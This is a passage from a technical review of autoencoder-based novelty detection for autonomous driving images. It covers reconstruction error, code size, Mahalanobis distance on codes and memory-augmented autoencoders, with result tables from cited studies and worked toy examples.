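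| Network | Skip connections | Pro-SiVIC, 50 passes | Pro-SiVIC, 1,000 passes | CARLA, 50 passes | CARLA, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 0.386 | 0.808 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Small | Yes | 0.405 | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.525 |
| Large | No | 0.716 | 0.902 | 0.884 | 0.332 |
| Large | Yes | 0.734 | 0.898 | 0.961 | 0.993 |

After 1,000 passes, skip connections helped the small network on Pro-SiVIC and the large one on CARLA. They made almost no difference to the large network on Pro-SiVIC and lowered the small network's AUROC on CARLA from 0.929 to 0.525. Mosin and colleagues also conclude that longer training helps, but it made two of the four networks much worse on CARLA.

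Each of these figures is somewhat uncertain because there were only 48 empty images and 50 novel ones, but sampling error alone could not explain the difference between 0.332 and 0.993. Differences between training runs might explain more of it. The paper gives one score per configuration, so it does not show how much the scores would vary with a different random seed. The 0.993 score is also the best of several results on the same test images, and an engineer who had only normal images could not have chosen the configuration that way.

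The researchers also tried four autoencoders from earlier work by Stocco and colleagues. Three of them were fully connected and had much narrower bottlenecks. One compressed each image to 64 numbers, another did so through several layers, and a variational one compressed each image to 2. Their AUROCs were between 0.820 and 0.897 on Pro-SiVIC, but 0.046, 0.165 and 0.202 on CARLA.

An AUROC of 0.046 is far below chance, and reversing the score would raise it to 0.954. The images with vehicles must therefore have differed consistently from the empty ones in a way that made them easier to reconstruct. The vehicles may have covered detailed background, or the two sets may have shown different stretches of road. A difference in background could also have affected the score of 0.993. The low scores also show that a narrow bottleneck does not guarantee higher errors on novel images.

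### New objects in real scenes

In *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested a more elaborate autoencoder on a much larger set of real photographs. The photographs came from Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of American dashcam images of city streets, highways and tunnels in all kinds of weather. Images labelled as containing a rider, train, motorcycle or bicycle counted as novel. They trained the network on 6,239 images without any of these and tested it on 902 normal images and 957 novel ones.

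The method, GANomaly, adds two networks to an ordinary autoencoder. One is a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from reconstructions and so pushes the autoencoder towards realistic output. The other is a second encoder, which compresses the reconstruction into a code of its own. If G is the autoencoder's encoder, E the second encoder and x̂ the reconstruction of an image x, the anomaly score is

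A(x) = ‖G(x) − E(x̂)‖

The score relies on the autoencoder failing to reconstruct a novel object, which should make the two codes differ. If a motorcycle reappears intact in the reconstruction x̂, the second encoder receives nearly the same image as the first, and the score stays low.

The network rebuilt a motorcycle in the corner of one test image "properly without any distortion". The training objective may have contributed to this, since it gave pixel accuracy 20 times the weight of either of the other two terms. Habib and colleagues had also adjusted the architecture to get the best possible reconstructions of these complex scenes, which was one of their research goals.

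The researchers tried two versions of the score, one with the second encoder and one that used the autoencoder's own encoder for both images. One version flagged only 3 of the 957 novel images and 16 of the 902 normal ones. The other flagged 53% of the novel images and 49% of the normal ones, which is close to guessing. They had even used 98 of the novel test images to choose the threshold, an advantage a detector on the road would not have.

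Habib and colleagues also report an accuracy of 96.3%, but this figure does not measure how well the method detects novel images, because they rescaled the scores of normal and novel images separately, using each group's own lowest and highest scores. Applying this to a new image would require already knowing which group it belonged to. They acknowledge that the result does not meet the aim of anomaly detection, and conclude that the method failed on driving scenes, although it had worked well on several handwritten digits.

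Some of the misses were due to the labels. One image labelled as containing a train showed no visible train, and other novel objects were so tiny or hard to make out that no detector could fairly be expected to flag them. The score also covered the whole image, so even a badly rebuilt bicycle might have changed it very little. The counts therefore do not measure how often the network rebuilt a novel object accurately, although the motorcycle is direct evidence that it could.

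Tests with debris are rarer still. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) tested methods on *Lost and Found*, a collection of real street photographs with small items such as cargo and toys on the road. One method was a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of network that also reconstructs its input. Because that network had learned to reconstruct only road, the paper includes a separate comparison restricted to the road area. Scores were higher there than over the full scene, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from buildings, trees and other ordinary background.

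*VAE-iForest* (2022) reports that a variational autoencoder combined with an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, found 82% of fallen objects in road-monitoring images. The objects were plywood, stones and patches of snow, and the researchers had added the plywood and stones by simulation. Objects added this way can have edges or lighting that make them easier to detect. The 82% recall also means little without the number of false alarms, and it measures the two methods together, so it does not show how well reconstruction error would have done alone.

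### Changes of scene, simulated and real

Kratz compared simulated and real images for changes of weather and landscape. The simulated images came from Pro-SiVIC, with sunny highway as the normal class and fog or a city as the novelty. The real ones came from Dr(eye)ve, a set of 74 driving videos, with sunny highway or countryside as normal and rain or a city centre as novel. Each case had about 6,000 to 7,000 training images. Unlike the highway network of Mosin and colleagues, Kratz's autoencoders had a true bottleneck, which reduced 196,608 pixel values to 512 numbers.

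The three detectors in the thesis used nearly the same autoencoder with different training objectives. The first trained it on reconstruction alone. The second, ALOCC, added noise to the input and a discriminator that judged the output. The third, GPND, used two discriminators, one for images and one for codes. Each detector had its own novelty score, but the thesis also gives the AUROC of the plain reconstruction error:

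| Training objective | Simulated fog | Simulated city | Real rain | Real city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.748 | 0.948 |
| ALOCC | 0.330 | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.705 |
| GPND | 0.516 | 0.543 | 0.514 | 0.486 |

The autoencoder trained on reconstruction alone did well on simulated images and worse on real ones, especially in rain. The comparison is inexact because rain and fog change an image differently. For ALOCC, foggy images had lower errors than sunny ones about two-thirds of the time. Fog alters nearly every pixel, but it also hides detail, leaving a smooth grey image that is easy to rebuild. An autoencoder can therefore miss a change across the whole scene, just as it can miss a grey car.

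The real-image results are probably somewhat optimistic. Kratz took five frames a second from five sunny videos and divided them at random into training, validation and test images. Nearly every normal test image was therefore taken a fifth of a second before or after a training image, while the rain and city images came from other drives. The network's errors on the normal images could have been low partly because it had trained on almost the same views.

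Kratz also considered Berkeley DeepDrive but left it out after initial tests suggested that it was harder. The thesis attributes the difficulty to the dataset's variety. Berkeley DeepDrive covers 100,000 drives, with many landscapes and camera angles, while the Pro-SiVIC images came from one simulated drive.

Two later studies used this larger collection, known as BDD100K, and included an autoencoder as a baseline. In *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional autoencoder on 12,454 images of clear daytime driving. Its reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.612 for rain, 0.640 for dusk or dawn and 0.780 for night. The AUROC for all three together was 0.750, but more than three-quarters of those images were taken at night, the easiest condition to detect.

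The researchers' own method did better in every case, with AUROCs of 0.757, 0.690 and 0.804 for the three conditions. Instead of reconstructing images, it trains a network to tell each training image from all the others, which places similar images close together in a feature space. A new image counts as novel if it falls far from the training images. Even this method had trouble with dusk and dawn. The researchers point out that some labels were wrong and that many images fell between categories, such as a "rainy" scene that looked like a clear day. Because of these problems, no detector could have scored close to 1 on this test.

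They also ran a test much closer to the problem of new objects. They removed every image with a pedestrian from the training set, leaving 4,571 images, then tested on 621 images without pedestrians and 379 with them. Their method had an AUROC of 0.726, or 0.792 when it also received neighbouring frames and the driver's actions. They did not run the autoencoder on this test, which would have given the most direct evidence on whether a pixel autoencoder misses pedestrians it has never seen.

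An earlier paper, *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, by Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues, compared the distributions of reconstruction errors. For an autoencoder trained on clear daytime images from BDD100K, the errors on clear-day, bad-weather and KITTI images largely overlapped, and only the errors on night images differed marginally. The researchers suggest that a very varied training set forces the network to represent complicated structure, and that information useful for detecting novelty may be lost inside the network. A simpler possible explanation is that street scenes differ widely in how much fine detail they contain, so the errors vary a lot even among normal images.

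### Few recent measurements

Very few measurements from 2025 or 2026 show how well a pixel autoencoder rebuilds unseen objects on a road. Tests of proposed remedies provide some further figures, including tests by Munawar and colleagues on patches of highway and tests on AnoVox, a benchmark of simulated driving scenes. Measurements may be scarce partly because many researchers consider the matter settled. *Conditioning Latent-Space Clusters for Real-World Anomaly Classification* (2023) states as background that a well-trained variational autoencoder will reconstruct unseen anomalies, and that specialised methods exist for this reason. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) mentions simulated unexpected conditions, such as weather changes, in its account of practical uses.

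Yet companies still build detectors on the original assumption. Multiverse Computing's *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a system that finds the drivable part of the image and reconstructs patches of it. The company says the autoencoder "fails to reconstruct anomalous objects" because it trained only on clean road. Restricting the input to the road surface should reduce errors from trees and buildings, but it doesn't stop the network from reconstructing a grey or dark object well. The company tested the system on a "curated dataset" without saying which objects it contained, so the results can't show whether such objects were a problem.

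The closest recent measurement used a walking robot instead of a car. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) trained several detectors on 30 hours of ordinary robot navigation, indoors and outdoors, and tested them on 180 ten-second recordings. Half of the recordings ended in a failure (a blacked-out camera, a blocked path or an obstacle that suddenly appeared close by). Half came from new offices and gardens, so the test mixed new scenes with new obstacles.

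The detectors that used reconstruction error had trouble with blocked paths when the view contained few visual features. This would be expected if plain surfaces are easy to reconstruct, as uniformly grey images were in tests by Yoon and colleagues. The variational autoencoder also produced false alarms on ordinary scenes with a lot of fine texture. Its pixel error was thus too low on some obstacles and too high on some harmless surfaces, similar to the errors on silver cars and tree crowns in KITTI.

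Wang and colleagues then scored the same trained variational autoencoder by how far its code departed from the distribution that training encouraged. This score detected failures better. They suggest that the code is a less noisy source of information than the reconstructed image. The code was also the more reliable score in the highway experiments when colour changed. On CARLA, however, its best AUROC was only 0.678, against 0.993 for the reconstruction error.

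## Restricting the bottleneck and checking the code

The most direct way to stop an autoencoder from reconstructing new objects is to shrink its code. If the code holds only a few numbers, the network minimizes training error by using them for patterns that many images share, such as the brightness of the road or the position of the lane markings. The code then has no room for a crate that never appeared in training, so the decoder should draw empty road in its place, and the reconstruction error should be high.

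On the toy strips, a linear autoencoder with a one-number code, trained on plain asphalt, replaces each pixel with the average of the four. It turns the pale crate, with pixels of 0.40, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.40, into four pixels of 0.55. The error is 0.0225, well above the threshold. But it also turns a white lane marking, with pixels of 0.40, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40, into four pixels of 0.65, for an error of 0.0625, nearly three times the crate's. To stop these false alarms, the engineer adds markings to the training strips and a second number to the code. The network can now set the middle pixels separately from the outer ones, so it redraws the marking exactly. It also redraws the crate exactly, and so misses it, because the crate differs from the marking only in having dimmer middle pixels.

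### Why convolutional codes are rarely small

As calculated earlier from its layers, the smaller highway network of Mosin and colleagues has a code more than twice as large as its input. The paper gives the bottleneck size as 512, which is the length of the vector used for the code-based score, but the decoder receives the full feature maps. Each position in these maps has 512 numbers for a block of 8 by 8 pixels in three colours, which contains 192 values. The code would therefore be smaller than the image only if there were fewer than 192 maps.

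Using fewer maps may not help much either. Mosin and colleagues also tested a convolutional autoencoder from Stocco and colleagues, with three pooling steps but only 16 maps at the end. For images of 320 by 192 pixels, its code has 15,360 numbers, a twelfth of the input. Its AUROC was 0.813 on the Pro-SiVIC images and 0.903 on the CARLA ones. The small Volvo network without skip connections, whose code is 32 times as large, scored 0.808 and 0.929. The two networks also differed in their other layers and in how they were normalised during training, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, 16 numbers per block may be plenty to record an edge, its angle and the colours on either side, which make up much of a piece of car bodywork.

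A fully connected layer in the middle of the network restricts it more severely, because one short vector has to describe the whole image, with no separate numbers for each block. Even this does not guarantee that the network will detect novel objects. Fully connected autoencoders with codes of 64 numbers and of 2 numbers scored far below chance on CARLA.

### How small the code should be

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, try to put the choice of code size on a theoretical footing. They begin with the identity shortcut. Suppose a linear layer with weights W₁ compresses D features into a code of d numbers, and a second layer with weights W₂ expands them to D features again. To copy every possible input, the two layers must satisfy

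W₁W₂ = I

where I is the D by D identity matrix. Cai and colleagues count D² equations and 2Dd unknown weights, and conclude that there is no solution if d is less than D/2. The conclusion is correct but weaker than it could be. The outputs of W₁W₂ fill at most d dimensions, so copying everything is impossible whenever d is less than D. The proof also simplifies the networks in their experiments, which have normalisation and ReLUs between these layers.

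Ruling out the shortcut does not rule out unwanted reconstruction, and Cai and colleagues say that networks with short codes still rebuilt some diseased regions. Their second result therefore concerns information. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify X, and the mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. If Xₙ is a normal image, Xₐ an abnormal one and Z the code, an ideal autoencoder satisfies

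I(Xₙ; Z) = H(Xₙ)  and  I(Xₐ; Z) = H(Xₙ)

Under the first condition, the code keeps everything about a normal image. Under the second, it keeps only the normal part of an abnormal image. Ordinary training encourages only the first, so Cai and colleagues recommend lowering the entropy of the code until it matches that of the normal images.

Suppose a road has only eight normal appearances, all equally likely, so that specifying one takes three bits. A three-bit code has eight values, and reconstructing every normal road perfectly uses all of them. An image with a crate must then share its code with an empty road, and the decoder outputs the empty road. A four-bit code has eight spare values, and training does not determine what the decoder outputs for those. With a two-bit code, different normal roads must share a value, so the network reconstructs some of them wrongly.

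To test the theory, Cai and colleagues trained autoencoders with codes of 1 to 128 numbers on normal medical images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives the AUROC on two collections of chest X-rays and two of brain scans.

| Numbers in the code | X-rays, RSNA | X-rays, VinDr-CXR | Brain scans, Brain Tumor | Brain scans, BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
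| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A code of four numbers worked best for the X-rays, while the two sets of brain scans needed 32 and 16. Cai and colleagues attribute this to greater variation among healthy brain scans, which come from different heights in the head. Reducing the code from 32 numbers to 4 would therefore have improved detection on the X-rays but seriously harmed it on the brain scans. A code of one number did worse than guessing on the Brain Tumor images.

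With the best code size, the plain autoencoder had a higher AUROC on all four collections than three more elaborate designs, including a variational autoencoder. That comparison favours the plain autoencoder, because the researchers chose its code size from the test results and left the other designs' code size at 16. The variational autoencoder was better at locating the tumours in BraTS2021, with a pixel-level average precision of 0.440 against 0.332 for the plain autoencoder.

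Cai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the code size from test results is undesirable, and hope to choose it by measuring the entropy of the training images instead. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods on medical images, also found code size to be the most effective control and describes setting it in advance as an unresolved problem. An engineer with only normal road images can't choose the size from the training error, because that generally favours the larger code.

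Roads also fit the theory less well than medical scans do. The proof assumes that an abnormal image is a healthy one with a lesion added and all the normal information intact. But a crate hides the road behind it, and no code can recover a lane marking that is missing from the image. Normal road images also vary far more than chest X-rays, which all show the same part of the body from much the same angle. By the theory's reasoning, a road autoencoder therefore needs a larger code, which leaves more room to encode novel objects.

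Bouman and Heskes used a two-number code, which is far too short for the identity shortcut, but their autoencoder still reconstructed shapes that were not digits almost perfectly. This doesn't contradict the entropy condition, because the count of numbers in a code is not its entropy. Two real numbers, stored with 32 bits each, can take up to 2⁶⁴ combined values. An engineer who follows the practical advice and chooses a very short code can therefore still get unwanted reconstruction.

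### A model of bare road

Compression is easier to justify if the network has to represent only the road surface. Creusot and Munawar (2015), in *Real-time small obstacle detection on highways using compressive RBM road reconstruction*, built a detector of this kind for small objects on highways. Radar and lidar have too little range and resolution to detect such objects at the distance a fast car needs. Their network was a restricted Boltzmann machine, which connects a layer of pixels to a layer of hidden units using the same weights in both directions. Vojir (2021), in *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction With Segmentation Coupling*, describes it as a small network that learned to encode patches of highway in a low-dimensional space.

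Creusot and Munawar tested the detector on synthetic textures and on real video of objects on highways. They report that the difference between a patch and its reconstruction picked out anomalies better than classic image processing. The detector never has to reconstruct trees or buildings, so a very short code can be enough for much of its input.

*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) points out that this approach does not address textured surfaces. *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network Using Negative Learning* (Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris, 2017) calls Munawar's earlier network "extremely compressive" and warns that extreme compression can severely damage the reconstruction of normal images unless their appearance is trivial. Coarse asphalt, repairs and lane markings would then all have high errors, as the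 marking did in the toy example.

In a companion paper, *Structural Inpainting of Road Patches for Anomaly Detection*, Munawar and Creusot (2015) trained a related model on 100,000 patches from 2,000 images of empty road. This model also learned to redraw lane markings and expansion dividers, the joints that cross the road at intervals. When they ran it as an autoencoder, lane markings disappeared from the error map. Text painted on the road is harmless, but because it was rare, it still produced the same bright patch as a real obstacle.

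Munawar and Creusot also describe the opposite failure, in which the model will miss an object that looks like a frequent road feature, as the toy network missed the crate once it could reconstruct markings. They do not report how often either failure occurs.

### Capacity and the margin

Making a network larger or smaller usually changes the errors on normal and novel images in the same direction. Zhang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection*, describe this trade-off with two averages. If ρₙ is the mean anomaly score of normal test images and ρₐ that of abnormal ones, they define fidelity as F = −ρₙ and sensitivity as S = ρₐ. Their sum is the detection margin:

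Δ = F + S = ρₐ − ρₙ

If both groups of scores follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, the AUROC depends only on the ratio of the margin to that spread:

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (√2 · σ))

Here Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u. Suppose the mean error is 0.0010 for normal images and 0.0030 for novel ones, and σ is 0.0010. The AUROC is then 0.92. A larger network that halves every error also halves the margin and the spread, so the AUROC remains 0.92. If the network halves the two means but the spread stays at 0.0010, the AUROC falls to 0.76.

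Zhang, Feng and Yang say that adding decoder layers raises fidelity but lowers sensitivity, because a decoder that copies local detail reconstructs normal and abnormal regions in the same way. Their method tries to get the first effect without the second. A mask stops each position from using its near neighbours, which makes local copying harder. A second path gives every position a summary of the whole image, which helps reconstruct normal content. Training also concentrates on the hardest regions of each image.

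The method reconstructs a pretrained network's features instead of pixels, and uses the average of the largest 1% of the errors as the score. The tests used medical scans of the brain, liver and retina. The table shows how removing parts of the method affected the results.

| Version | Mean score, normal | Mean score, abnormal | Margin | Spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.0876 | 0.1191 | 0.0315 | 0.0192 | 0.877 |
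| Without the mask | 0.0742 | 0.0964 | 0.0222 | 0.0162 | 0.841 |
| Without the summary path | 0.0941 | 0.1250 | 0.0310 | 0.0201 | 0.865 |
| Without all three changes | 0.0888 | 0.1082 | 0.0194 | 0.0154 | 0.821 |

Without the mask, the network reconstructed normal images better, but abnormal images improved more, so detection got worse. Without the summary path, abnormal images had the highest scores in the table, but the AUROC fell because the scores of normal images were also higher and more scattered. A change that raises the error on novel objects can therefore still make detection worse.

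The formula fits these results closely, predicting an AUROC of 0.877 for the complete method and 0.814 for the version without any of the changes. A mask can also be too wide. The widest one tested left each position with no useful context, and the network's remaining connections reconstructed both normal and abnormal regions better again, so the margin shrank.

This is good evidence that the margin matters, but weaker evidence about decoder depth, because none of the seven versions they compared changes only the number of layers. They also did not test road images. A wider margin relative to the spread would also explain why skip connections helped the large network on CARLA.

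An engineer cannot train a network to maximise the margin directly, because measuring sensitivity requires labelled abnormal images. The margin is also an average over the abnormal images in the test, so a large margin can come entirely from detecting yellow cars, even if the network misses every grey one.

### Measuring how unusual the code is

Another approach keeps the code the same size and checks whether its values are normal. Denouden and colleagues proposed this for novel images that the decoder can reconstruct well but whose codes are far from those of the training images. In the simplest case, the points on the diagonal line discussed earlier, normal codes spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The point (100, 100) has zero reconstruction error, but its code of 100 is about 345 standard deviations from the mean.

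For a code with several numbers, Denouden and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance:

D_M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the code of the new image, written as a column, and μ is the mean of the training codes. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each number in the code varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance therefore measures how unusual the difference between z and μ is for normal images, rather than its absolute size.

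Suppose a code has two numbers, the brightness of the road and the brightness of the sky, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, because sunshine raises both. The codes (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but (2, 2), a very bright day, has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, while (2, −2), a bright road under a dark sky, has one of 6.3.

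The full novelty score adds this distance to the reconstruction error:

novelty(x) = α · D_M(z) + β · ℓ(x, x̂)

The second term contains the reconstruction error ℓ between the image x and the output x̂. Denouden and colleagues set α to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the distances on held-out normal images, and they set β the same way using the errors on those images. This prevents one term from dominating the other and requires no novel examples.

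The black tyre from the toy example had an error of 0.0004, about the same as ordinary road. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the distances and 0.0002 for the errors, α is 2 and β is 5,000. An ordinary image with a distance of 1.2 and an error of 0.0004 then scores 2.4 + 2.0 = 4.4. If the tyre's code has a distance of 6.3, the tyre scores 12.6 + 2.0 = 14.6, and a threshold between the two scores flags it. If its code also has a distance of 1.2, the tyre gets the same score as the ordinary image.

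The check takes little computation to run in a car. Guo and colleagues had earlier compared each new code with its nearest neighbours among the training codes, which requires storing those codes and searching them for every image. Computing the Mahalanobis distance requires only a mean and a covariance matrix.

Denouden and colleagues tested the combined score on their single-digit autoencoders. At the code size where reconstruction error worked best for each digit, adding the distance improved the AUROC for eight of the ten digits and raised the average from 0.917 to 0.928. For the 8, the hardest digit, the AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.836, but for the 5 it fell from 0.920 to 0.802. The effect depended strongly on code size, as these AUROCs for networks trained on the digit 2 show.

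| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | Error and distance combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 128 | 0.715 | 0.871 |
| 512 | 0.691 | 0.662 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

Using reconstruction error alone, the detector worked best with a code of four numbers and got worse with longer codes, as the theory of Cai and colleagues would suggest. With the distance added, codes of 16 and 64 numbers worked best. Checking the code therefore let the network use a larger one, which should also help it redraw normal images.

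That advantage disappeared with very long codes. One likely reason is that the covariance matrix is hard to estimate at that length. For a code of 512 numbers it has 131,328 separate entries, estimated here from only about 5,000 images of each digit. The full highway code, with 491,520 numbers, is far too long to treat this way without first reducing it.

The pattern was less regular for other digits. For networks trained on the digit 0, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.854 with 128 numbers in the bottleneck and 0.954 with 256. For the digit 1, it was at least 0.998 at every bottleneck size. Denouden and colleagues did not test road images, and they left natural photographs and normal data with several classes to future work.

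### New objects with ordinary codes

In a linear autoencoder, the reconstruction error measures how far an image is from the subspace of images that the decoder can produce, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far along that subspace it lies. An image far from all the training data must therefore score highly on at least one of them. This is not guaranteed in deep networks. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the code do not always reveal anomalies, because anomalies can have codes close to those of normal images.

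In their examples, the strange shape at (−4.2, −5.2) had a code well away from those of the training digits, so a distance check would probably have caught it. The blend of a 0 and a 1 came from (0.535, −0.353), where the codes of the two digits meet. It had a very low reconstruction error and a code among normal ones, so the combined score would probably have passed it as normal.

The Mahalanobis distance is especially weak in such places because it assumes that normal codes form a single cluster. Suppose a one-number code is near −5 for open highway and near 5 for tunnels, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Together, the groups have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.1, so a typical highway or tunnel image is at a distance of 0.98. A novel image with a code of 0 is unlike either group, yet its distance is 0, the lowest possible. Modeling the codes as a mixture of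 several clusters would fix this example, but the engineer would have to choose how many to use for a varied set of road images.

Small objects cause a further difficulty in convolutional networks. The code-based score of Mosin and colleagues, which worked well on Pro-SiVIC and poorly on CARLA, uses only the average of each feature map. In the small network, a Pro-SiVIC image gives maps of 960 positions, and a crate of 20 by 20 pixels would cover about nine of them. Even if the crate raised a feature by 1.0 at all nine, the average would rise by less than 0.01, and a passing shadow could easily change it by more. Scoring each position separately would avoid this dilution, but each code would then describe only a small block of the image, and a block from the side of a crate can have much the same code as a block from a guard rail.

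## Memory modules that rebuild images from stored normal patterns

A check on the code fails when a new object has an ordinary code. A memory module replaces the code with a mixture of stored codes, fitted to normal images during training, and passes that mixture to the decoder. If the stored codes describe only road, the decoder should draw road where the crate is, and the reconstruction error should be high. The best-known version is MemAE, the memory-augmented autoencoder that Gong, Liu and colleagues described in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019). Some other detectors, such as PatchCore, also have a "memory bank", but they measure distances to stored features of a pretrained network and don't reconstruct anything.

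### How MemAE rebuilds an image

The memory consists of N vectors, called slots, each as long as the code. Training adjusts them together with the weights of the encoder and decoder. For a new image, the encoder computes a code z, and the module compares it with each slot mᵢ using the cosine of the angle between them:

d(z, mᵢ) = z · mᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖mᵢ‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1:

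wᵢ = exp(d(z, mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(d(z, mⱼ))

The module then sets every weight that doesn't exceed a cut-off λ to zero, and divides the others by their sum so that they add up to 1 again:

vᵢ = wᵢ if wᵢ > λ, otherwise 0

ŵᵢ = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

The decoder receives the weighted sum of the slots and never sees z itself:

ẑ = Σᵢ ŵᵢ mᵢ

Suppose a memory has three slots, for a lane marking, plain asphalt and foliage. The code of the pale crate from the toy example has similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 to these slots, and the cut-off is 0.35.

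| Slot | Similarity | Weight after softmax | After the cut-off | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane marking | 0.9 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.55 |
| Asphalt | 0.7 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.45 |
| Foliage | 0.1 | 0.198 | 0 | 0 |

If the decoder mixes strips in the same proportions as their codes, combining a marking (0.40, 0.90, 0.90, 0.40) with asphalt (four pixels of 0.40) gives about 0.40, 0.67, 0.67, 0.40. The crate's real pixels are 0.40, 0.70, 0.70, 0.40, so the error is only 0.0003, and the detector misses the crate even though no slot contains one. With a cut-off of 0.40, only the marking would remain, and the error would rise to 0.02, well above the threshold of 0.0010. But a worn lane marking as bright as the crate would then cause a false alarm.

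The cut-off is even more important in a large memory. For video, Gong and colleagues used 2,000 slots. The largest possible weight before the cut-off occurs when one slot matches the code perfectly and all the others point the opposite way:

e / (e + 1,999 · e⁻¹) ≈ 0.0037

Even then, the other slots together supply more than 99.6% of the mixture, so every image would produce roughly an average of the whole memory. The small differences between these averages still carry information about the input, and a decoder can learn to amplify them, so a memory without a cut-off may restrict the network very little. A cut-off of 1/2,000 (0.0005) removes the 1,999 opposite slots and gives the matching slot all the weight.

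Gong and colleagues recommend a cut-off between 1/N and 3/N. At 1/N, a slot passes if its exp(d) is above the average for all slots, so hundreds could remain. At 3/N, its exp(d) must be more than three times the average. Since exp(d) cannot exceed 2.72, no slot can pass unless the average similarity is below about −0.1.

A hard cut-off jumps abruptly, which makes it difficult to train through. Gong and colleagues therefore compute it with a ReLU:

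vᵢ = max(wᵢ − λ, 0) · wᵢ / (|wᵢ − λ| + ε)

With a tiny ε, this is almost exactly wᵢ above the cut-off and 0 below it. Training also penalises the entropy of the final weights, which is large when many slots share the weight:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · (−Σᵢ ŵᵢ log ŵᵢ)

The final weights in the table have an entropy of 0.69, which would be 0 if one slot had all the weight. The penalty is mild with α set to 0.0002.

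This design fixes one failure of linear autoencoders. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the mixture always lies among the slots. The point (100, 100) on the diagonal, which a linear autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, would get a high error unless a slot lay that far out. The memory gives less protection in the gaps between groups of normal codes, because a mixture of two slots can land in a gap, as the crate did.

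### Small gains on small images and fixed cameras

Gong and colleagues compared MemAE with the same autoencoder without a memory, and with a version that had a memory but no cut-off or entropy penalty. For MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they treated one class at a time as normal and averaged the results. The other three tests used surveillance videos, in which things such as cars, bicycles and fighting counted as abnormal. The table gives the AUROC.

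| Test | No memory | Memory without cut-off or penalty | Complete MemAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| UCSD-Ped2 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| CUHK Avenue | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |

The complete method improved detection slightly in every test. Even with it, a novel photograph from CIFAR-10 scored higher than a normal one only 61% of the time. On ShanghaiTech, the most varied video collection, the memory made detection worse until Gong and colleagues added the cut-off and the penalty.

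On UCSD-Ped2, MemAE reached an AUROC of 0.932 with only its cut-off removed and 0.937 with only its entropy penalty removed. An autoencoder with no memory, trained with a penalty on large values in its code, reached 0.929. This much simpler restriction therefore achieved roughly half of MemAE's gain.

In the example reconstructions, a MemAE trained on 5s turned a 9 into a 5 of similar shape. On a UCSD-Ped2 frame, its errors were concentrated on a vehicle and a bicycle that the plain autoencoder had reconstructed well. The memory added less than a millisecond of processing time per frame.

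These results date from 2019, and none involves a moving camera. A fixed camera shows the same pavement and buildings in every frame, so a few memory slots can cover most of the background, whereas the background seen from a moving car changes constantly. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) lists MemAE among the surveillance methods that often perform worse in driving scenes because of camera movement and complexity.

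The video scores also depend on information that a car wouldn't have. Gong and colleagues rescaled the errors in each video using that video's lowest and highest values, which are known only once the video ends. Ji and colleagues removed this step from their own evaluation to make it more realistic.

### New objects from stored parts

A MemAE slot can hold either the code of a whole image or the features at one position. Gong and colleagues used single positions for video because whole scenes were too complex. This brings back the problem of familiar parts in an unfamiliar whole, because the memory matches each small piece to normal patterns separately, and the decoder may receive a combination that never occurred in training.

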